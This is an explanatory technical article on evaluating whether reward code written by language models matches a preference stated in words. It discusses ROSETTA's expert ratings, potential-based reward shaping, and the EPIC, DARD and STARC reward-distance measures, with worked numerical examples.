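# Judging whether reward code matches a preference stated in words

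## What reward code is and what it means for it to match a preference

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent, such as a simulated robot arm, observes the *state* of its surroundings (such as the positions of a ball, a target and its own gripper), takes an *action*, and receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy over many attempts to increase the total reward, in which later rewards usually count for somewhat less. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions. A trajectory produced by a policy is called a *rollout*, which most people watch as a short video.

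A reward function turns states and actions into rewards, and engineers have traditionally written it by hand. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as slow work for experts. It presents one of several systems in which a language model instead writes the function as a short program, from a goal in ordinary language. Such a program is *reward code*, and the sentence it should express is the *stated preference*. The person who typed the sentence often cannot read the program, and even someone who can has no obvious way to test whether the two mean the same thing.

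### From a sentence to a behaviour

In 2026 Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, in *ROSETTA*, presented a system that takes casual remarks about a robot's behaviour and rewrites its reward code to suit. Freelance annotators watched a video of a robot arm in a simulator, typed what they would like changed, and then watched the retrained arm. One of the paper's opening examples concerns an arm whose original task is to push a ball onto a target. The remark was "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." The system produced these lines:

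```
speed = norm(st[:,7:10])
over = speed > 0.02
rew -= 0.5 * over
```

The top line computes a speed from the three axis velocities in the state. The next line yields 1 if that speed is above 0.02 and 0 otherwise. The last line subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the speed is over that limit. A learning algorithm then trains a policy on the complete reward function, which includes these lines, and the annotator watches the result.

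"Slow it down" has become "stay under 0.02", which is a decision the speaker never made. The shape of the penalty comes from the researchers. In their prompts Srivastava and colleagues told the language model that slowness calls for a fixed cap on speed, with no extra reward for going slower still, since a robot that loses reward for all movement will stall. So a speed of 0.03 costs exactly as much as a speed of 3. (Whether 0.5 is enough to change anything depends on the size of the other rewards.)

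The speed being penalized seems to be the ball's. According to the simulator documentation reprinted in the paper, those three columns hold the linear velocity of an object in the scene, and "object" excludes the robot, whose state has a different format. If `st` is the ball's state, the code penalizes a fast ball but not an arm that swings quickly before touching it. That may be what the annotator wanted, but the "it" in the remark could refer to either the ball or the arm.

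### Where meaning can go missing

Some of what a person means can be lost at every step between their wish and the result they see. The person puts the wish into a sentence, someone or something interprets the sentence, the interpretation becomes reward code, training with that code produces a policy, and the person watches a video of that policy.

People leave things out when they speak. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) uses the request "I'd like the JetBlue flight" as an example, and concludes that a listener learns that the speaker likes the airline but should stay unsure whether the speaker likes expensive flights in general. Xie and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, and it became clear only from the rollout that the instruction hadn't specified which way up the torso should be.

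In ROSETTA, one language model interprets and rewrites each remark before another writes any code. Given "no, get it to the center", the first model has to work out that "it" is the ball, that "center" is the middle of the target, that "no" rejects the performance but not the goal, and that an earlier request to start further back still applies. The model can misinterpret a remark. After watching a ball roll in a big circle, one annotator suggested that the robot might use its gripper to just rotate the ball. The rewritten version had the gripper rotate the ball directly towards the goal. The annotator gave the resulting video 50 out of 100, the neutral point of the scale, and then explained that the robot should stop pushing the ball to the goal and make it spin in place.

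One of the paper's opening examples appears to be the same request, shown with its code. The code multiplies a term for the ball's spin by a term for its velocity along one axis, so a ball that spins in place gets no reward from that product. This is a reasonable implementation of the rewritten sentence, and the error occurred one step earlier, when the request was rewritten.

Code can also depart from a sound interpretation of the preference. *RF-Agent* (2026), another system for generating reward functions, has the language model write a new summary of the finished function, because hallucinations and later modifications can leave the code at odds with the original design idea. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a walking robot. It chose the right quantities (forward velocity, uprightness and torso height) but combined them so that the robot lost reward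 for walking faster than 1 metre per second or standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which the task treats as a mistake. The discrepancy was easy to see because the benchmark had its own reward function to compare against.

Reward code cannot express some preferences. In ROSETTA's shorter tasks, the reward function receives the current state but no history, so it cannot record that a pause is over. For a request to pause 2 cm above a sphere and then continue down, Srivastava and colleagues report that the most successful agents paused above the sphere and stayed there.

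Training can also introduce errors. The algorithm may fail to find the behaviour that the reward favours, or may find one that scores well in a way nobody anticipated. A video shows the policy from only a few starting positions, and the viewer may be tired or may care about something that wasn't in the sentence.

These systems' automatic checks catch almost none of this. Xie and colleagues run each new program and return any error messages to the language model, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero, but these are errors such as bad syntax and mismatched matrix shapes. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes similar unit tests, which check that the code runs and returns output of the right shape and type. A walking reward with a height limit of 1.2 metres passes these tests. A computer can check in seconds whether code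 compiles and executes, which are two of the three requirements that Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) list in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* for turning language into reward code. The third is that the code accurately reflects the original intent.

### Dense reward and the success condition

Reward code of this kind usually defines what counts as good in two separate ways. The *success condition* is a yes-or-no test, such as whether the ball is on the target. The *dense reward* is a number computed at each step that rises as the agent gets closer to success. Agents need the dense reward because they rarely succeed early in training. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a signal at the end shows whether the robot completed the task, but not whether a given action helped, did nothing, or undid earlier progress.

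ROSETTA puts the success test in one function, `evaluate`, and the dense reward in another, `compute_dense_reward`. The dense reward function typically takes the distance between an object and its target, applies a hyperbolic tangent and subtracts the result from 1, so the reward rises smoothly towards 1 as the distance shrinks. It then adds a bonus for episodes that pass the success test.

Reward code may not match the preference it was written to express. In one failure that Srivastava and colleagues document, a robot had to pick up an apple, and the language model set the gripper's target 0.1 units above the apple's centre, although the apple is only about 0.05 units high. A comment in the code gave the plausible reason that the gripper should approach from above. The robot still learned the task, which the researchers attribute to a correct success condition and some luck. In the template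 for these longer tasks, reaching the target position earns at most 5 and success earns 10, which suggests that once the robot had grasped the apple by chance, the larger reward led it to repeat the grasp. The next version of the code kept the wrong height. This time the robot kept trying to pick up the apple without lowering the gripper far enough, and both its success rate and the annotator's satisfaction score were 0.

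The speed penalty raises the same issue, though less obviously. The published lines change the reward but don't include the success condition. If that condition still checks only whether the ball has reached the target, a policy that ignores the request and pushes the ball as fast as before counts as a complete success.

### Semantic match, optimizability and rollout satisfaction

Srivastava and colleagues propose three kinds of measurement, and each covers a different stretch of the chain.

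*Semantic match* is how closely the goal in the reward code matches the goal in the stated preference, judged from the text. It covers both how the sentence is interpreted and how that interpretation is turned into code. In *ROSETTA*, roboticists supplied the ratings. For the speed example, a rater would have to decide whether a flat penalty above 0.02, on that particular object, fairly expresses "slow it down". The *ROSETTA* project page gives three reasons for judging the text directly: human satisfaction is noisy, a rollout video is a noisy way to communicate a policy, and small quirks of training can produce bad behaviour that has little to do with what the code was meant to achieve. However, reading the code cannot recover a wish that the speaker left out of the sentence.

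*Optimizability* is how well a learning algorithm can train a policy to meet the reward code's own success condition. It describes the link from code to policy and is usually measured by the success rate, the share of test rollouts in which the policy meets that condition.

*Rollout satisfaction* is how content the person who stated the preference is with the trained policy's behaviour. Srivastava and colleagues call this alignment and treat it as the measure that ultimately matters. Their questionnaire covers whether the robot did what was requested, whether anything got worse, whether the robot changed in ways nobody had asked for, and whether the annotator is more satisfied than before. Measuring satisfaction has the advantage of testing the whole process, from the stated preference to the video of the resulting behaviour, but a low score doesn't show whether the code was wrong or the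 code was right and the training was poor.

A good result on one measure does not imply a good result on another. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about rewards that track progress through a task. They write that such a reward may improve a policy without representing progress accurately, and that an accurate estimate of progress may be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

### Why a match is hard to establish

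Much earlier work on generated rewards, including the system Eureka, treats the problem as a search with a known scoring rule. Write $R$ for the reward function, $A(R)$ for the policy that the learning algorithm $A$ produces from it, and $F$ for a *fitness function* that scores policies. The task is then to find

$$R^* = \arg\max_R F(A(R)).$$

If the goal is fixed in advance, an engineer can write $F$ once, and it can then score any candidate reward function without further human effort.

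When a person watches the latest policy at round $t$ and makes a new request, the system should instead maximise $F_t$, that person's satisfaction with the next policy. Srivastava and colleagues describe this function as unknown and dependent on time. Nobody can write it down, so the only way to learn its value for a given $R$ is to train a policy on $R$ and ask the person. The answer applies only to that person and that request, and the next remark may reverse it. There is normally no reference reward either, meaning a reward function accepted as correct that others can be measured against. Experts have written such functions for standard benchmark tasks, but not for a request that an annotator has just typed.

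A high success rate is good evidence that the learning algorithm could work with the reward code, but very weak evidence that the code matches the stated preference. Success rate is convenient because the computer reports it during training anyway, but the language model that wrote the reward may also have written the success condition, so a misreading can shape both. Srivastava and colleagues found that their system sometimes nearly ignored a preference in unusual wording and returned the previous reward function almost unchanged. The resulting policy trained and scored well, but on the old task. When annotators chose among several retrained policies, their favourite had the highest success rate only 66% of the time.

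### Four ways of judging

One can judge the match by having people or a machine compare the code with the stated preference, or by examining behaviour, either from existing recordings or from a newly trained policy.

Training a policy takes more computation than the other ways of judging reward code. ROSETTA's ball-pushing task took 20 million simulated steps for each reward function, or 400,000 episodes of 50 steps each, and placing a sphere in one of two bins took 100 million steps. The researchers trained policies on up to three variants of the code from each run of ROSETTA. The amount of computation is one reason for interest in recorded trajectories. Tayal and colleagues describe CARD, a system that uses feedback from trajectories to refine reward code without training a policy at every round.

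| Way of judging | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read the code | People who understand both reward design and the simulator, and a rating form | Skilled time for every pair of sentence and program; the ratings are partly subjective |
| A machine compares the texts | A language-model judge or another automatic measure | Little per comparison, but people must check the judge, since a critic can share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code |
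| Run the code on recorded behaviour | Trajectories, and either human judgements of them or a reference reward | Little computing once the recordings exist; gives no evidence about behaviour that they lack |
| Train a policy and watch it | A simulator, a learning algorithm and, ideally, the person who stated the preference | Tens of millions of simulated steps or more for each reward function in ROSETTA's short tasks, plus the viewer's time |

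## Theory: which differences in reward code change behaviour

A learning algorithm receives only the numbers that reward code returns, not its text, so a score of how similar two programs look can misjudge whether they produce the same behaviour. Changing the last line of the speed penalty to `rew += 0.5 * over` would alter only one character, but it would produce the opposite behaviour because the robot would earn a bonus for speeding. Dividing every reward by 100 would change numbers throughout a program but not which policy is best.

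Comparing the returned numbers directly doesn't work either. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward function $R$ and a large multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart yet rank all policies identically. Conversely, $\epsilon R$ and $-\epsilon R$ are almost equal when $\epsilon$ is tiny, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

Behaviour depends on that ranking. A policy's expected *return* is the total reward it collects on average, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 if later rewards count in full and less than 1 if they count for less. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return.

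### Changes that leave the optimal policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified which changes to a reward function are always safe. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is one. The other is *potential-based shaping*. The designer picks a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state, and adds to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ the term

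$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If $\Phi$ is minus the distance to a target, the agent gains a little for each step towards the target and loses a little for each step away. These gains and losses cancel along the way. Over a trajectory of $T$ steps they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because it doesn't choose where it starts. With $\gamma$ below 1, the other term approaches zero as the trajectory gets longer. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

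Klassen (2016), in lecture slides that share the paper's title, illustrates this with a bicycle. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. One move forward and one back now total $2 - 1 = 1$, so the agent does better by circling forever than by reaching the goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm reported an agent that behaved this way. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point because they had rewarded it for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away. The fix is to assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to successive positions, so that moving back subtracts an extra 3. A move forward and back then totals $2 - 4 = -2$, the same as without the bonus.

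Potential-based shaping is also the only kind of added term that is safe in every environment. Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind may make a suboptimal policy look optimal unless one knows more about the environment. Any potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even one that rises with distance from the target and so gives the agent a small reward for each step away from it. An expert reading such code would probably mark the term as a mistake, and it would probably slow learning.

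Potential-based shaping can change how easily a reward is optimized without changing the goal that the code expresses. Ng and colleagues found that a well-chosen potential can cut learning time substantially. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid on which its moves succeeded 80% of the time, and the potential was based on a rough estimate of the steps remaining, the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A training run of limited length may therefore succeed with the shaped reward and fail with the unshaped one.

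The guarantee has conditions that matter for robot tasks. If an episode stops after 50 steps, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is not negligible, and the agent in effect receives extra reward that depends on where it finishes. Without discounting, the potential must be zero in the state that ends the episode. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) adds that even in the infinite-horizon case, shaping preserves the ranking of trajectories only if they share the same distribution of starting states.

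The guarantee does not cover the dense reward in ROSETTA's template, because the agent receives that reward at each step for being near the target, not just for getting nearer. This is harmless when the task is to stay near the target. When the robot must approach an object and then do something else, the outcome depends on whether the later rewards are large enough to make it move on.

### A constant added at every step

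Suppose someone adds the same number $c$ to the reward at every step. If all episodes last 50 steps, every policy gains $50c$ and their ranking stays the same. If the agent can end the episode, a policy's gain depends on how long its episodes last.

In an invented example, a robot earns 10 for touching a target, which ends the episode, and each episode lasts at most 50 steps. If the robot also gets a bonus of 1 per step, touching the target at step 10 earns 20 and waiting until step 50 to touch it earns 60. The best policy is to hover next to the target until time is nearly up. If the bonus is replaced with a cost of 1 per step, and falling over also ends the episode, walking to the target in 30 steps earns $10 - 30 = -20$, while falling over at step 2 earns $-2$.

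Adding a constant to the reward is a form of shaping in a discounted task that never ends. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) notes that a shift of $c$ is equivalent to a potential of $c/(\gamma - 1)$ in every state. This equivalence fails when episodes end, because the program then stops adding the constant. The rule for ending an episode is usually elsewhere in the simulator, so a reader who has only the reward function cannot tell whether a constant is harmless.

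### The speed penalty in numbers

The penalty of 0.5 for each step above the speed limit raises a similar problem. The figures below are invented and are not ROSETTA's.

An episode lasts 50 steps, and the robot earns an undiscounted reward of 3 per step once the ball is on the target. A robot that moves fast finishes in 10 steps and earns 120 over the other 40. The speed penalty applies 10 times and subtracts 5 in total, leaving $120 - 5 = 115$. A robot that stays under the limit takes 30 steps and earns 60 over the remaining 20. The best policy therefore exceeds the limit, even though the code contains the right term with the right sign.

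With a penalty of $p$ per fast step, the fast robot earns $120 - 10p$, which falls below 60 only when $p$ exceeds 6. The threshold is 6 because each fast step covers as much ground as three slow ones, which saves two steps worth 3 each. The penalty in the code is one twelfth of the level needed to satisfy the request.

| Rules (invented numbers) | Fast robot | Slow robot |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty 0.5; 3 per step after finishing | 115 | 60 |
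| Penalty 6; 3 per step after finishing | 60 | 60 |
| Penalty 7; 3 per step after finishing | 50 | 60 |
| Penalty 0.5; finishing ends the episode and pays 100 once | 95 | 100 |
| The same, with rewards discounted by 1% per step | about 86 | about 74 |

The last two rows keep the penalty at 0.5. If the robot receives a single reward for finishing, it gains nothing by hurrying, and a small penalty is enough to slow it down. Discounting by 1% per step makes an early reward more valuable, so the fast robot again gets the higher return. The discount factor is a setting of the learning algorithm and is not in the reward code. To judge whether 0.5 expresses "slow it down", a reader therefore needs to know the size of the other rewards, the rule for ending the episode and the discount factor, as well as the lines that mention speed.

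Raising the penalty to 100 would make the slow policy best by a wide margin, but the robot would then incur large penalties for most quick movements before it had learned to finish the task, and it might stall.

### EPIC: comparing two reward functions without training

A hand calculation is enough to compare two policies. To compare whole reward functions, researchers have proposed distances that measure only the differences that change behaviour. These distances are *pseudometrics*, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes as suitable because they can assign a distance of zero to two functions that aren't identical.

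Gleave and colleagues introduced the first, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It treats two reward functions as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential-based shaping. The computation has two stages.

The first stage, *canonicalization*, removes any shaping. For a transition from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, it replaces the reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

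Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently from distributions the researcher chooses. The term $R(s,A,S')$ averages the reward for leaving $s$, and $R(s',A,S')$ does the same for $s'$. Any potential attached to those states also appears in these averages, so it cancels. The last term removes a constant shift.

An invented world with two states, X and Y, shows the cancellation. The true reward is always 0, and someone adds shaping with $\Phi(X)=0$, $\Phi(Y)=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Moving from X to Y now earns 9, moving back earns $-10$, staying in X earns 0 and staying in Y earns $-1$. Averaged over both next states, the reward is 4.5 from X and $-5.5$ from Y, and the overall average is $-0.5$. The canonical reward for moving from X to Y is $9 + 0.9(-5.5) - 4.5 - 0.9(-0.5) = 0$, so the shaping has cancelled out.

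The second stage computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards on a sample of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change the distance.

On a three-by-three grid, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a dense one that looked different. Two other rewards, Path and Cliff, had a distance of 0.27 although they share an optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into a cell with a penalty of 4. Watching a trained agent on a grid where it never slips would not have revealed this difference.

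EPIC also limits *regret*, which is the reward lost, as measured by $R_A$, when an agent follows the best policy for $R_B$ instead of the best policy for $R_A$:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

$\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the rewards, and $K$ grows when the optimal policies make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $16/(1-\gamma)$ is 1,600, so at a moderate distance the bound rules out very little. The bound is more useful for showing that regret approaches zero as the distance does.

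In experiments, the distance was more informative than the bound. Gleave and colleagues learned several reward functions for a maze and compared each with the maze's true reward, measuring distance on transitions from random behaviour. Two learned rewards were at distances below 0.07, and policies trained on them did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Policies trained on two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, did far worse. The same pattern held in a maze with the wall moved.

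A poorly chosen coverage distribution can make the distance misleading. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except that one remote spot gave more reward than the goal. Random behaviour rarely reached that spot and expert behaviour almost never did. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 when measured on random behaviour, 0.00005 on expert behaviour, and 0.40 on a mixture of the two, which travelled further. A policy trained on Mirage did about as badly as one trained on the worst of the learned rewards.

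### DARD: leaving out impossible transitions

EPIC draws states independently, so it includes rewards for impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping from one side of a room to the other in a single step. Gleave and colleagues intended this, since a transition that is impossible in training may become possible later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) objects that a reward function learned from data was never trained on such jumps and returns arbitrary numbers for them.

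Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, keeps the correlation stage and changes the first one. It uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

$S'$ is now a state that the model predicts from $s$, and $S''$ is one that it predicts from $s'$, so the averages cover nearby transitions instead of every pair of states.

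One test case was a hand-written program that returned a correctly shaped reward for every physically possible move and random noise for impossible ones. In a task where an agent steers between bouncing balls, the program's distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. Policies trained on the program's reward did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Reward code written by a language model could easily contain such a discrepancy. For example, it might compute speed from the change in position, which gives an absurd value for an impossible jump.

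EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order on a simulated two-joint arm. It gave them distances of 0.165 and 0.182 from the true reward, but the policy trained on the first earned 33, while the policy trained on the second earned 82. DARD ranked them correctly.

DARD needs an accurate transition model, and its results hold only if the physics stay much the same after training. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a bound on regret, and they advise against using DARD where neighbouring transitions all have nearly equal rewards, because small errors then dominate the comparison. Their example is a robot with short time steps and a smooth reward based on distance to the goal. Much of the dense reward code that language models write fits this description. Noise should matter less for programs, which compute their values exactly, than for the learned rewards that Wulfe and colleagues had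 in mind.

### STARC: guarantees in both directions

Skalse and colleagues, including EPIC's lead author Gleave, later criticized both distances and proposed a family of distances called STAndardised Reward Comparison, or STARC. They start from a fuller account of equivalence. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 5 and 5. In a simulator without randomness, this means that rewards for impossible transitions can take any value.

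A STARC distance takes three steps. It canonicalizes each reward so that shaping and redistribution vanish, divides the result by a measure of its size, and then measures how far apart the two results are. One way to canonicalize is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$, even a random one, and compute

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under that policy and $S'$ is a next state that the environment can actually produce. This requires estimating $V^\pi$ but not finding an optimal policy.

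The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues also proved that it bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, where regret is the return lost by relying on the wrong reward, as a share of the range between the best and worst possible returns. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss. If the distance is large, there is at least one pair of policies for which relying on the wrong reward causes a large loss.

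That choice is the basis of their main criticism of EPIC. EPIC's bound on regret uses the overall size of the rewards, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same. An agent might then lose almost everything it could have gained while the bound still looks satisfactory. They also showed that EPIC can give a positive distance between two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment, and that some of the original results fail when its two stages use different distributions, which Gleave and colleagues had allowed. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments, because regret is always zero in an environment where actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment in advance, so the distances it gives may change if the environment does.

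One objection to DARD is that impossible transitions can still affect it. For example, in a world of three states in a loop where actions make no difference, two rewards that are both zero for every possible transition can have a positive DARD distance because they differ on transitions that never occur.

To compare the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated small random environments and 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC, which is a moderate improvement. Replacing the formulas for size and distance in EPIC lowered its correlation to 0.052.

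The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, but a robot arm's states and actions are continuous. For an arm task, Skalse and colleagues therefore had to estimate the distance from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward scored 0.90, though the correct distance is 0. A reward with a second, lesser target scored 1.26, and one with the sign reversed scored 1.71. The estimates put these rewards in the right order, so they can rank candidates, but they are too inaccurate to set a threshold below which reward code counts as correct.

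Low regret also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. In the invented speed example, a penalty of 5.9 gives the fast robot 61 and the slow one 60, while a penalty of 6.1 gives them 59 and 60. The two reward functions are almost identical and choosing the wrong one loses only one point, but the first favours the fast robot and the second favours the slow one. If 6.1 matches the person's wishes, they hardly care which robot they get. If they care a great deal, the correct penalty is much larger, and the distance is useful only if it is measured from that larger penalty.

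### The missing reference reward

All three distances need a reference reward, and a newly typed request comes without one. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Muslimani and colleagues object to EPIC and DARD for this reason, and *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) extends the objection to STARC. These last two papers propose measures that rely on ranked trajectories or policies instead.

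Several reward functions fit the sentence "slow it down". One applies a fixed penalty above a speed limit. Another applies a penalty proportional to speed, so the penalty at a speed of 3 is a hundred times the penalty at 0.03. A third doesn't depend on speed and penalizes finishing before step 30, and a fourth limits the speed of the arm but not the ball. In general, scaling or shaping can't turn one of these into another, so they rank policies differently. A distance between reward functions can measure how much they differ, but it can't identify which one the speaker meant.

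As a partial solution to this, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing many reward functions with one another and looking for clusters, because a result that several methods reach independently is more likely to be correct. A cluster is weaker evidence when one language model wrote all the candidates, since a single misreading of the sentence could produce a large, tight cluster.

The distances are still useful for narrower tasks. If two readings of a request lead to reward functions at distance zero, the system doesn't need to ask the speaker which was intended, but asking may be worthwhile if the distance is large. When a system revises existing code, it can also measure the distance between the old and new versions. A distance near zero would expose the failure that Srivastava and colleagues observed, in which an oddly worded request left the reward function almost unchanged.

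## Experts reading the code

Measuring a distance between reward functions requires a correct one to compare against, but an expert can compare the program directly with the sentence. Reward code is suited to this kind of reading because it contains named quantities, thresholds and often comments, whereas a neural network that scores images contains only numerical weights. Zhang and colleagues describe reward programs as relatively interpretable and easy to modify. They also warn that the difficulty shifts to dividing up the task, choosing what to measure and getting reliable access to it. If the simulator doesn't expose something that matters, the code can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour. A reader therefore has to notice what the program leaves out, which is harder than checking the lines it contains.

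### How ROSETTA's experts rated the code

Srivastava and colleagues collected 116 preferences in 35 sequences, with one annotator making all the requests in each sequence. Twenty sequences had four requests each and came from two short tasks, in which a simulated arm pushes a ball to a target or places a sphere in one of two bins. The other 15 had two or three requests each and came from three longer tasks: stacking cubes, sorting objects into bins, and putting objects in a drawer.

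In the short tasks, the policy controls the arm directly and the language model writes the whole reward function. In the long tasks, the robot chooses among ready-made skills (pick, place and push), and the model fills in a template with a target position, a dense reward and a success condition for each stage.

Annotators could word their requests however they liked, but the researchers restricted the content. The instructions allowed at most one comment on overall behaviour and one on an object's orientation, and ruled out comments on speed. The researchers also disallowed requests that depended on the history of the episode. Some forbidden requests got through, including "go slower, that's stressful to watch", but the experts were mostly judging requests that reward code could express. Srivastava and colleagues report that about 80% of the requests changed what the task required.

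ROSETTA translates each request three times. GPT-4o rewrites it as a *grounded preference*, a clear sentence about the objects in the scene. GPT-4o then turns that sentence into a plan made of stages, and o1-mini turns the plan into code. For "nestle the ball into the bin", the plan included a stage that rewards placing the ball in the corner of the bin "with a tight threshold". The code then has to give that threshold a number. (Both models date from 2024, so the scores may understate what newer models can do.)

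Roboticists rated each translation. They first watched a video of the environment, then read a document with the request, the grounded preference, the plan and the code, and filled in a form with these questions:

| Translation | Rated from 1 to 7 | Answered yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Request to grounded preference | How correctly does it interpret the request? | (none) |
| Grounded preference to plan | How accurate and precise an attempt is it at encouraging the desired behaviour? | Are steps missing? Are steps unnecessary? Is the strategy bad overall? |
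| Plan to code | How accurate and complete an attempt is it at encouraging the desired behaviour? | Does it miss part of the plan? Is the reward too sparse to match the meaning? Are there logic errors? Are there common-sense errors? |

Experts were asked to rate the plan against the grounded preference, even if that preference misstated the request, and to rate the code as though the plan were reasonable. Rating each step separately shows which one introduced an error. When ROSETTA misinterpreted the request to make the ball spin in place, a perfect plan and perfect code for the wrong preference could both have earned a 7, and only the rating of the grounded preference would have dropped.

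One drawback is that no expert rated the code against the original request. The closest they came was a yes-or-no question near the end about whether they would have interpreted and approached the request similarly. The published table of results omits the answers to this and the other yes-or-no questions. Those answers might have been more useful than the ratings, because an answer such as "a step is missing" identifies a fault, which a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't do.

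The form also told experts to judge common sense, logic and meaning, and not to predict whether the reward would work. That makes sense if "work" means that a learning algorithm can find the best policy, because success rates already measure this. But reward code also determines which policy is best, and that is part of its meaning. An expert following these instructions could highly rate the speed penalty of 0.5 in the earlier invented example, even though it was too small to make slowing down worthwhile.

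According to the form, experts could mainly read the dense reward and refer back to the success condition as needed. An expert who reads only a new speed penalty could easily overlook that the success condition still doesn't account for speed.

### The scores

Srivastava and colleagues rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 100 and averaged them. They also published a "cascading" score, the product of the three ratings. The table also includes the product of the three published averages for comparison.

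| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 80 | 36 |
| Request to grounded preference | 95.7 | 80.0 |
| Grounded preference to plan | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Plan to code | 84.6 | 82.9 |
| Product of the three averages | 70.7 | 59.7 |
| Published cascading score | 78.1 | 78.6 |

In the short tasks, the experts judged that ROSETTA nearly always interpreted the request correctly, and they rated its planning and coding lower. In the long tasks, interpretation scored lowest, possibly because scenes with more objects give the model more to misinterpret. For example, an annotator asked the robot to put the light-coloured items in one bin and the dark ones in the other. The grounded preference put the apple and orange together and the baseball and tennis ball together. A rater has to decide whether that division is right, including whether an orange counts as dark.

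The code scored about the same in both groups, even though the long tasks come with a template that sets much of the structure. The template may not have helped much, or the longer tasks may have offset its benefit, and the averages don't show which.

It is also hard to say whether 85 is a good score. Srivastava and colleagues compared ROSETTA with the earlier systems Eureka and Text2Reward, and with versions of ROSETTA that lacked one component, but the published comparisons cover only success rates and the annotators' satisfaction, not the experts' scores. If the same experts had also rated code that a roboticist wrote for the same requests, without knowing which was which, their ratings would show how much of the missing 15 points is due to the language model. Some of the gap might come from raters who seldom give a 7.

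The experts may have read only a sample of the long-task code. On a scale with a maximum of 7, the three long-task averages correspond to exactly 5.6, 6.3 and 5.8, which ten whole-number ratings could produce. A single whole-number rating for each of the 36 preferences couldn't average 80.0. The nearest possible averages are 79.8 and 80.2 if the researchers divided by 7, or 79.6 and 80.1 if they set the lowest rating to zero. Other combinations of raters and preferences would fit too. With ten ratings, changing one of them by a single point would move a published average by 1.4.

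### The cascading score

The published cascading scores are well above the products of the averages, by 7 points for short tasks and 19 for long ones. The average of several products can differ from the product of several averages, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. If one request scores 100 on all three translations and another scores 50 on all three, each translation averages 75, and multiplying those averages gives 42. The products for the two requests are 100 and 12.5, which average 56. This is higher than 42 because the low ratings fall on the same request.

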